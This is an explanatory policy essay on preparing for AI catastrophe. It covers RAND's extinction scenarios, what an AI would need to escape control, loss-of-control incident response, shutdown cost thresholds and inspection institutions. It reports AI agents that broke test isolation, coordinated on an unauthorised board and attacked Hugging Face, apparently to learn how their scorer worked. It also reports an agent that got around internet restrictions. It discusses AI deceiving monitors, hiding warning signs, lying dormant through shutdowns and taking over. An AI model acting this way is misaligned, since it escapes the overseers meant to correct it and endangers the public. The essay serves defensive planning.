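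The nuclear war scenario did not disprove the hypothesis. Vermeer writes that even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, radiation and resulting cold would probably leave survivors, because people are too widely scattered and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Such a war could still kill a large share of humanity, so it remains a concern for anyone trying to prevent a global catastrophe.

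The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways AI might contribute to nuclear war, according to the RAND report. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI system might deceive leaders with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might break into the systems that control the weapons.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives reasons to think governments will not let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Enemies could manipulate the data an AI system receives, and nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train one on. RAND researchers who examined how AI might lead to a major war also thought this unlikely, partly because leaders usually try to contain a crisis and fear nuclear retaliation. These arguments are about what governments have reason to do, so they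 are weaker evidence about what a government would do if it panicked or trusted its AI too much.

Some measures against nuclear war would also help if an AI system caused it. A false warning of incoming missiles could come from a faulty computer or from an AI system that faked it. Officers can catch either error by checking the warning against a separate kind of sensor, unless the AI system has falsified that reading too. Keeping AI out of launch decisions is specific to AI, but reducing the number of weapons limits the damage however a war begins. After a war, survivors would need the same food reserves and resilient foods whether a person or an AI system had started it.

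Pathogens came closer to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. His team still thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100 percent lethal, and that AI could help spread it quickly. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. To kill them, an AI system would have to keep acting after the pandemic had destroyed most of society. The team could not show that this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out either.

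Deliberate climate change was the clearest threat. Vermeer's team did not think faster warming from carbon dioxide would kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic produced in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team therefore considered this a true extinction threat, but it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in carrying it out.

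The best defence against these gases would come before their release, because emergency services could do little once the gases were in the air. Inspectors could look for factories making them in unusual quantities, without needing to know whether a government, a company or an AI system had ordered the work. This remedy is general even though it acts quite early, because anyone using this route would need the same enormous factories.

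### The abilities an AI system would need

RAND's team concluded that an AI system would have to do four things to cause extinction by any of these routes. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running when no people remained to maintain it.

Only alignment directly addresses the AI system's goal. Ordinary security at laboratories and factories would make it harder for the system to gain physical control. Defences against fraud could limit its ability to persuade people, although someone would also have to monitor it for deception. Ordinary preparedness has no obvious equivalent for keeping an AI system dependent on people, because hazards such as earthquakes and viruses do not rely on human maintenance. Keeping the system dependent involves deciding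 how much of the power supply and machinery robots can run alone. Another RAND paper warns that a software update might one day put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI.

AI systems' dependence on people gives defenders some protection today. If a pandemic killed most power station workers and technicians, the computers running the AI system would probably shut down. But this protection weakens as automation improves, and it does not protect people from an AI system that misjudges how much it depends on them.

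The study is also limited because it considered each route mainly by itself, though the report acknowledged that an attacker might combine them. A pathogen would not have to kill nearly everyone if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors gathered. A small surviving population might also die in a later natural disaster that a larger one could have endured.

More importantly, all three routes rely on things that people already understand, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would find others. RAND also found that nobody would cause extinction by these routes without intending to, but this leaves out the indifferent AI that Yudkowsky and colleagues described, which kills people by taking the energy they need. The study is therefore good evidence about whether familiar weapons are enough to cause extinction, but much weaker evidence about everything a superintelligence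 might do. It also does not cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving disease monitoring, because these measures reduce the risk of extinction from AI or any other cause. He also recommends AI safety research, even to people who doubt that AI could kill everyone, because it would help prevent smaller and more likely harms.

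### Molecular manufacturing and brain emulation

Early writers on the Singularity expected other technologies to lead to it or arrive with it. Two of these were molecular nanotechnology (also called molecular manufacturing), which Bostrom discussed, and brain emulation, the copying of human minds into computers. RAND's extinction study analysed neither.

The evidence on the dangers of these technologies is theoretical, because nobody has emulated a human brain or built a general-purpose machine that copies itself from ordinary materials. Researchers can therefore compare their risks only by thinking through what each technology would do.

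People might contain runaway self-copying machines as they would a pathogen, by detecting them early and isolating the area, whether a terrorist, an AI system or an accident had released them. But nobody knows what such machines would consume or how fast they could spread, so there is no equivalent of a respirator or vaccine to test. If an AI system kept redesigning the machines, a defence that worked against one version might fail against the next.

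An emulated brain would pose risks more like those of an AI system than those of a disease. Someone could copy it many times and perhaps run it much faster than a living brain, so people would need ways to check its intentions and limit its access to other computers. Pandemic defences and food reserves would help only if it caused a pandemic or a food shortage. Emulating a trustworthy person might produce better goals than training an AI system would, but the emulation could contain errors, and even a perfect copy might change with experience.

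### An AI system that can try again

For most of these disasters, preparedness and AI safety overlap more late in the causal chain than early. The early steps often happen inside a computer, where an AI system's goals and abilities matter most. Later, the harm is physical, and people can treat an infection or replace a lost harvest without knowing who was responsible. Factory inspections and smaller nuclear arsenals are exceptions because they act early on physical things that any attacker would need.

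The pattern is less reassuring if the source of the harm remains active. An AI system that keeps running after releasing a pathogen could release another designed to get past the vaccine for the first. After an accidental laboratory leak, no one is planning a second release. Terrorists may try again, but police can usually arrest a small group.

Even good defences can fail if attacks are repeated often enough. Suppose each attack has a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and better air filters, monitoring and vaccines would lower this to 2 percent. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe, assuming the attacks are independent.

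| Number of attempts before people stop the system | With ordinary defences (10% each time) | With better defences (2% each time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% |

Better defences prevent most of the danger if people can stop the system after three attempts, but mainly delay the outcome if people cannot stop it at all. A system that learned from its failures would do better than the table shows, while one that revealed itself at the first attempt might not be able to try again.

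Being able to retry individual steps matters even more. In Olvera's seven-step example, someone with one try at each step has less than a 1 percent chance of completing the plan. With three tries at each, the chance is about 39 percent. Defenders can reduce the number of tries by limiting supplies and investigating suspicious failures, but this becomes harder if the AI system controls its own laboratories.

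How long an AI system can wait depends on how secure its position is. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risk, published a discussion of RAND's study that includes the argument that once people had permanently lost control, an AI system could wait as long as it needed and try many methods. This is a serious objection to relying on the difficulty of any single attack. But until it had secured its position, the system would have to avoid detection, keep its computers running and act before people replaced it or switched it off.

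General defences are most valuable during that earlier period. They may keep an attack from becoming a global catastrophe and give people time to trace its source. But if the source is an AI system, people also have to find its copies, cut off its access and stop it from acting again, even if a vaccine is controlling the outbreak it caused.

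## Shutting down an AI system in an emergency and surviving the shutdown

When criminals break into a computer network, responders usually detect the break-in, verify what has happened, contain the damage, remove the intruder and restore normal service, in that order. An AI system that had escaped control would call for the same five steps, but it might resist the responders, and containing it might mean cutting off networks or electricity that everyone else needs.

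In May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University published *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for such emergencies. He first asks whether people could regain control. If they could not, a response plan is useless and only prevention helps. If they could, but only through extreme sacrifice, responders need a plan suited to whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

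People might lose control by accident if many AI agents competed for electricity or money faster than anyone could supervise them. The agents wouldn't be trying to defeat the responders, so breaking the links between the agents should stop the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. People can reset such breakers quickly.

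For adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what responders do, Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. More senior officials would authorise each higher step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

The accidental category is so broad that it also includes a gradual handover of decisions to AI, like the one Bernardi and colleagues describe, in which people forget how to do the work themselves. A circuit breaker that reacts to sudden changes would not trip during such a handover. Switching the systems off would also do more harm each year, because fewer people could take over from them.

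### Detection and verification

Public bodies run most of the systems that detect other disasters, such as seismometers and disease monitoring, but the developer of an advanced AI holds most of the evidence about it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a scenario in which an AI company's new model speeds up AI research. The company's testers doubt that they could tell if the model were lying, and its worried employees don't know which official to call. The paper borrows its remedies from other fields, proposing inspectors based inside AI companies as they are in nuclear plants, a hotline staffed by people who would understand the call, and regular drills.

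The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence analysts use to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts agree beforehand on signs to watch for, and the paper proposes seven for AI, including scheming, deception and manipulation of people. Thousands of troops near a border are hard to hide, but a deceptive AI system would try to hide these signs, which is also a weakness of the ones Ajeya Cotra proposed.

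Even a clear warning sign may not lead to action. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

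After a natural disaster, officials can usually verify what happened more easily because they can go and look at the damage. After a widespread computer failure, they would have to work out whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or an AI system, perhaps using computers that the attacker had already compromised. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public while false messages filled people's feeds. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

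*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise. Participants played senior American security officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The priorities that emerged were rapid analysis of the attack, resilient infrastructure and a plan made in advance. Any large cyberattack would call for the same things, so this part of the work overlaps heavily with ordinary preparedness.

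### The attack on Hugging Face

A real attack by AI agents tested detection and verification in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

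METR's independent investigation, also of August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident fits neither of Gruetzemacher's categories neatly, because the agents worked together against a real target, but the evidence does not suggest that they were trying to free themselves from human control.

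Much of the response to the incident required ordinary security work, such as noticing an intrusion, tracing it and closing the way in. The precaution that failed, isolating test models from the internet, was also ordinary security work. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) quotes the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt calling it a "basic control measure". Monitoring what agents write to one another is more specific to AI, and it might have revealed the plan before the attack began.

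A week may be acceptable for tracing a break-in that is already over, but it would be far too long if the system were still spreading. OpenAI also owned the agents, so it could stop them without cutting off anyone else's network or power. Responders might not be able to do that in a worse case.

OpenAI responded more drastically to a smaller incident in September. On September 20, a research agent got around internet restrictions to contact an outside chatbot. By September 25, Freedom Bunker reports, the company had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It kept this containment in place until it could verify the fix, as Gruetzemacher advises for adversarial cases. The pause mainly burdened OpenAI, and nobody needed stored food to get through it.

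### Containment

Gruetzemacher wants responders to target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI system needs to keep running. He sorts emergencies into three classes by how much of this infrastructure people would have to shut down. In Class 0, responders need to disrupt at most one data centre. In Class 1, they seriously restrict infrastructure, such as by closing many data centres or cutting networks. In Class 2, governments shut down essential infrastructure on a wide scale, including power, and accept terrible losses to prevent something worse.

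Quarantine, like Class 1, breaks the connections through which harm spreads. But health officials know roughly where infected people can be, whereas an AI system may be running on machines that no authority has identified or can reach. Some of those machines would probably be in other countries, and Gruetzemacher admits that his framework includes little on international cooperation.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considers three measures the United States could take alone, at short notice, if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

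The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces a pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, so many data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might respond with nuclear weapons of their own.

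The second measure is to shut down the internet. A complete shutdown is unlikely because data can take many alternative routes, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services. The third is to release a specialised AI that hunts the hostile one or competes with it for computing power. This would do less harm to everyone else if it worked, but nobody has shown that it would work, and people might lose control of the second AI too.

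Vermeer concludes that preventing such an emergency is paramount. He is much more hopeful in another 2025 RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, which he wrote with Chad Heitzenrater. In their summary, they argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics, mathematics and computation, so engineers could base defences on them.

Their example is two people who want to exchange a secret message while a superintelligent AI tries to read it. As the assumed AI becomes more capable, the two people keep their keys offline, shield their equipment and switch to stronger codes. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. However intelligent the AI is, it can't work out the message without the key. It could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key, but the attempt might fail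 or expose the AI, and requiring several people to approve each action makes persuasion harder.

These two papers are compatible because they concern different times. Vermeer's three measures apply once an AI system has spread everywhere and can survive without people, while the safeguards in the second paper have to be in place before that happens. Somani and colleagues deal with the period in between, when people might still detect and contain a problem, and they warn that containment may fail if the system has gained significant control over resources by then. Together the papers make a strong case for acting early, but they do not show that the safeguards would work, since a secret message is much simpler to protect than a country's power grid.

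*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum reply to RAND, makes a similar criticism but still supports the attempt. It points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm would also stop a company or government from using an obedient one to seize power, whereas alignment alone would not.

### Removal and recovery

Officials can relax a quarantine as cases fall and tighten it again if cases rise. After an AI emergency, a quiet network would be weaker evidence of safety than falling cases are, because a hostile system might stay inactive until the shutdown ended. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to remove the threat before they restore the networks.

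An accidental failure may need only a simple repair, such as disabling the mechanism the agents were using to coordinate. Whether the failure was accidental or the system was hostile, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them. He also thinks an AI designed to hunt other AIs would be more useful at this stage than in the first hours. The surest method against a hostile system is to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected permanently, but he doubts governments would accept this unless the damage had been enormous.

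The longer it takes to remove the AI system, the more harm the shutdown does. Gruetzemacher expects that even a few days without digital infrastructure could severely disrupt supply chains, and removal might take much longer. Reserves would then have to last until engineers finished checking the networks, possibly well after the AI system stopped doing visible damage.

Recovery is the stage most similar to that of other disasters, since people's basic needs are the same. The main exception is that officials could not rebuild everything as it was, since that might recreate the conditions that let the AI system escape. Gruetzemacher also thinks people should judge a recovery partly by whether it leaves them free to change course later, so one that restored electricity but left a small group in permanent control would be a failure.

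### How reserves make leaders more willing to act

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two forms of resilience. One aims to ensure that people can always regain control, however capable the AI becomes. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless equipment under human control regularly authorised them to continue, and every large power station could have a physical off switch that cannot be disabled over a network. Much of this work is specific to AI, although the switch would also help against human hackers.

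The other form aims to help people survive the shutdown itself, through reserves of food and medicine and backup power. Leaders who know that people can live through several weeks without networks are more likely to order a shutdown while it can still work. This is the clearest case of indirect overlap between preparedness and AI safety.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. A shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of catastrophe is greater than

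p* = S / L

where S is the harm the shutdown would do and L is the harm it would avert. Suppose that cutting networks in many countries would kill 20 million people, mostly through hunger and lack of medical care, and that the AI system would otherwise kill 1 billion. The threshold is 20 million divided by 1 billion, or 2 percent. If reserves halve the deaths from the shutdown to 10 million, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

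The lower threshold also saves time. If officials put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent on Monday and their estimate doubles each day, it reaches 1 percent on Tuesday and 2 percent on Wednesday. With reserves they can act a day earlier, which could matter a great deal if the AI system is still spreading.

The next table extends the example to Gruetzemacher's three classes. All the figures are invented, and the measure in each row is assumed to avert 1 billion deaths.

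| Measure | Deaths it causes | Threshold | Threshold if reserves halve those deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing one data centre (Class 0) | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| Cutting networks in many countries (Class 1) | 20 million | 2% | 1% |
| Cutting electricity worldwide (Class 2) | 600 million | 60% | 30% |

Reserves make almost no difference to the first decision, because the threshold is already tiny. They matter most for the blackout, because without them officials would have to be fairly sure of a catastrophe before ordering one. Gruetzemacher says the threshold for each class should be roughly proportional to the damage its measures would cause. He also requires extremely high confidence before Class 2, which makes sense if a blackout would do nearly as much harm as the AI system.

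The calculation assumes that the shutdown would work. If it had a 50 percent chance of working, every threshold in the table would double. Cutting networks would then be justified only if the chance of catastrophe were at least 4 percent without reserves, or 2 percent with them.

Greater willingness to act helps only when leaders must decide whether to shut a system down. Gruetzemacher notes that circuit breakers trip automatically, so reserves would not make them trip any sooner, though they would still reduce suffering afterwards. In adversarial cases, he thinks reserves might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would have more reason to expect people to carry out the shutdown.

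Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest part of this to improve, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their findings. How far a government should go also depends on how cost-effective it is to prepare for a long loss of industry. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls this general kind of spending "no regret" investment, meaning it helps people whether or not a new danger appears.

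### Household supplies and company exercises

Some governments already ask people to prepare for short interruptions. On October 22, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) announced new advice for British households on what to do if everyday services fail. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks*, the recommended supplies include three days of food that needs no cooking, three litres of drinking water per person per day, cash, and a battery-powered or wind-up radio. The campaign is about threats such as storms and cyberattacks, but the list would also suit a deliberate network shutdown, because cash still works when card payments fail and the government can still reach people by radio.

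The campaign coincided with a very small shutdown of this kind. Officials temporarily took government websites offline as a precaution after someone found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that millions of sites use. The decision was easy because most people can manage for a while without a government website. Going without food deliveries or electricity would be much harder, and three days of supplies would not last through a removal that took weeks. The Australian state of New South Wales advises people to plan for 14 days at home, or 42 litres of drinking water each at the British rate.

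Many British shoppers followed the advice. IBTimes Australia's *Britain Tells Households to Stockpile Three Days of Supplies* reports that sales of bottled water rose by 67 percent in the first ten days and sales of tinned and jarred food by 37 percent. Shops could restock because deliveries were running normally. If people waited to buy until a government announced a shutdown, the same rush might empty the shelves just as deliveries stopped. Even modest advice can draw political criticism, and an audience member on a BBC programme accused the defence secretary of scaremongering, but giving the advice in quiet times is safer than giving it during an emergency.

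AI companies are also preparing for emergencies, though mostly not for shutting down an AI system. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been considering what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

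Curi says the planning focuses on the political aftermath, especially educating members of Congress who might write new laws. She does not describe any drill in which an AI company worked with power companies, hospitals or food suppliers to practise shutting down its systems. Companies may hold such drills privately. If they don't, nobody will know in advance which essential services would fail when a widely used model went offline. A bill in Congress would require a kill switch on advanced AI, but experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off every AI system. Nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

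### False alarms

A low threshold means most shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose officials put the chance of catastrophe at 1.5 percent in the network example. Doing nothing would lead to 15 million deaths on average. A shutdown would kill 20 million people without reserves and 10 million with them, so shutting down is the right decision only with reserves. But there would be a 98.5 percent chance that no catastrophe was coming, in which case the government would have killed 10 million people unnecessarily.

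Few leaders would accept that bargain, and perhaps they shouldn't, because their estimate of the risk could easily be wrong by more than a percentage point. The calculation can't correct a poor estimate, and it is most useful for comparing measures and showing what reserves are worth.

Officials could avoid many false alarms by starting with smaller measures that also help them identify the cause. Isolating one data centre does little harm, and if the attack stops, they may have found its source. They cannot rely on this entirely, because a hostile system might pause its attack to avoid attention, or spread further while they wait.

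Automatic circuit breakers create another kind of false alarm. Gruetzemacher wants a damaged breaker to disconnect the AI system by default, so that nobody can defeat it by sabotaging it, but an ordinary fault would then disconnect the system too. A hospital that relied on the system would need staff who could work without it, which is a reason to test both the breakers and the backup arrangements regularly. A hostile government might also fake an AI emergency to make another country switch off its own infrastructure. Reserves would reduce the damage in all these cases.

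### Emergency powers

A government that wanted to silence its opponents could abuse the power to cut networks. In October 2026, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that fear of AI could make officials too ready to claim emergency powers. Many American states wrote their emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. Some of these laws cover almost any human-caused disaster and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or take over private property.

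During the pandemic, Michigan and Pennsylvania settled the limits on their governors' emergency powers too late, after the governors had already used them. A 1945 law allowed Michigan's governor to extend emergency declarations indefinitely until the state's supreme court struck down the law. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

The Cato Institute proposes that an emergency declaration require objective findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would require new evidence. The law would also exclude the most sweeping powers. A governor could still act in the first hours of an emergency.

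These limits are sensible for most AI incidents, but an adversarial one would be hard to handle within them. Removing the system could take longer than 14 days, and the best evidence for continuing might be a suspicion that it was hiding. Legislators would also need a way to meet and vote while the networks were down. Paper records and a meeting place that does not depend on the internet would help, as they would after a nuclear attack or a solar storm.

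Reserves that make a necessary shutdown easier for people to bear would do the same for an abusive one, so a dishonest government could keep the networks off for longer before the public turned against it. Preparedness therefore conflicts with political freedom here, which is a good reason to agree on legal limits while building the reserves.

### When the shutdown would be the greater disaster

The most severe measures could cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. Vermeer's nuclear option might start a nuclear war. A worldwide blackout would stop water pumps, refrigeration and medical equipment, and Gruetzemacher expects it would harm billions of people. Vermeer adds that people need computers and communications to fight a hostile AI. If the AI had robots that survived the shutdown, or could restore itself from backups, people might lose more of their ability to fight than the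 AI did.

A blackout that is unlikely to work may not be worth ordering. In the earlier table, a blackout would kill 600 million people and, if it worked, avert 1 billion deaths. With only a 50 percent chance of working, it would save 500 million people on average, so it could not be justified even if the catastrophe were certain. If reserves cut deaths from the blackout to 300 million, a blackout with the same chance of working would be justified once the probability of catastrophe passed 60 percent.

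Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence would change two of these numbers. The blackout would be meant to prevent the deaths of all 8 billion people, which alone would lower the threshold for using it to 7.5 percent. But if a superintelligence would almost always survive a blackout, the blackout might have only a 1 percent chance of working. It would then save 80 million people on average and kill 600 million, or 300 million with reserves. Reserves therefore help leaders most when an AI system is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown but weak enough for the shutdown to stop it.

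## Whether institutions built for nuclear, biological and natural disasters can govern AI

Before officials can shut down a dangerous AI system, they have to learn that something has gone wrong, find the computers involved and reassure other governments that they are not under attack. Institutions already do this kind of work for epidemics, nuclear materials and air crashes. The table compares six of their functions with the nearest equivalents for AI.

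| Function | Established example | AI counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Countries notify the World Health Organization of possible international health emergencies | Developers test and monitor their models | The developer holds most of the evidence, and a model may hide the signs |
| Control of scarce inputs | Supplier countries restrict exports of uranium enrichment equipment | The United States licenses exports of advanced chips | Customers can use chips in another country over the internet |
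| Inspection | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks stocks of nuclear material | Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres | Copying a model leaves the number of chips unchanged |
| Incident reporting | Airlines report accidents and near misses | Developers report dangerous behaviour by their models | A crash is obvious, but an intrusion by an AI agent may go unnoticed |
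| Independent audit | American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants | Outside evaluators could work inside AI companies | Models change within months and may behave differently under test |
| Crisis communication | Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963 | The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in 2026 | A government may not know what an AI agent from its own country has done |

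### Counting plutonium and counting chips

IAEA inspectors work much like accountants. For each plant they need to know how much nuclear material it held at the start of a period (B), how much it received (R), how much it shipped (S) and how much it held at the end (E). The material unaccounted for is

M = B + R − S − E

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 80 and ends with 510 must account for the missing 10 kilograms. Some of that may be measurement error, but the IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take samples, so a plant can't simply invent its figures.

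The method works because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make without large, unusual plants. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly checked what Iraq had declared. The IAEA then sought wider rights to look for undeclared work.

The same sum works for chips. If a data centre starts with 100,000 advanced chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors find 112,000, someone has to account for the other 3,000. But if an employee copies a finished model to a computer abroad, no chips are missing and M is zero. The count also doesn't show whether the chips trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather. To find out, inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips did, and companies would resist handing over any that exposed their trade secrets.

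Another difference is that a company can rent chips abroad and use them remotely, whereas uranium enriched abroad has to travel in shipments that inspectors can follow. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

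This is a weak foundation for shared inspection because one rival imposes it on the other. China's government objected to the rule, and Chinese companies were already ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. If those efforts succeed, American export records will cover less of the world's computing power.

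The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model may also fall. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After five years, about 3,100 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. Chip inspection is therefore most promising for the largest training projects over the next few years, and offers little protection against a model that has already leaked.

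### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying that they comply. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

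Countries spent years negotiating a verification system for biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Verification is difficult partly because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on discovering that a quantity such as 10 kilograms is missing.

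The convention still has value. It gives countries a legal basis for prosecuting people who make such weapons, and no government now openly defends having them. But the convention also shows that governments can agree on a ban without agreeing on any way to check compliance.

AI falls between the nuclear and biological cases. Training a leading model still takes a large site that uses a lot of power, which inspectors could find as they can find an enrichment plant. The finished model is more like a pathogen, because a small copy is enough to start again. Negotiators who want inspections would do better to focus on training and to reach an agreement while it still needs such large sites.

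An understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is even weaker than the convention. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations the understanding covers. Compliance would be hard to check because an update could remove the need for human approval without changing the weapon's appearance.

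### The capacity to halt AI

Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that these problems call for institutions made for AI alone. They propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor advanced AI development around the world and stop it on demand. Its main purpose is to prevent dangerous systems from being built, whereas the emergency shutdowns Gruetzemacher describes are for systems already running.

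Barnett and Scher separate building the Off Switch from deciding to use it. They expect that the world will eventually need a "Halt", a global moratorium on advanced AI until researchers can justify confidence in proceeding, perhaps for decades. People who doubt the need for a Halt could still support building the Off Switch as a precaution.

They compare this plan with three alternatives: a race by the US government to control AI worldwide, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. Under the Off Switch and Halt, they rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and the risk of a bad permanent political order as medium. They rate each alternative as high on at least one of the four risks. The ratings are the judgement of two people who favour the plan, so they summarise the argument for it and are not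 independent evidence.

Barnett and Scher also say the plan would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and would be incomplete, since people would still have to make AI safe during the Halt. The medium rating for a bad political order points to a further problem. An authority able to stop AI development everywhere would have to monitor much of the world's computing, and whoever captured that authority could decide who was allowed to use advanced AI.

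The plan overlaps somewhat with preparedness. Barnett and Scher argue that the same monitoring and enforcement would reduce risks from terrorism and international instability. That is plausible where terrorists need advanced AI. The plan would not help with a natural epidemic or a volcanic eruption, and its main purpose remains specific to AI.

The best reason for a new institution is that no existing one has the necessary powers or skills. The IAEA's inspectors know how to measure plutonium, but they have no right to enter a data centre and little experience of judging a training run. Disaster agencies mostly act after harm begins, whereas a Halt has to come before anyone builds the dangerous system. But much of the new institution has yet to be designed. Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions, including which computers to monitor during a Halt and how to tell whether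 anyone is using known computers to break it.

### Extending existing bodies

New international institutions take a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty that underlies most of its inspections came into force only in 1970. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, an agency that takes 17 years to acquire its main powers will be too late.

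Politics may slow it further. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. These obstacles would also hinder a large extension of the IAEA's powers, because its member countries would have to agree to it.

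Smaller extensions of an agency's role are easier. Aviation regulators can cover AI in aircraft, and cybersecurity agencies can take reports of intrusions by AI agents, using the staff and legal powers they already have. New York has created an office for AI oversight but placed it inside the state's financial regulator.

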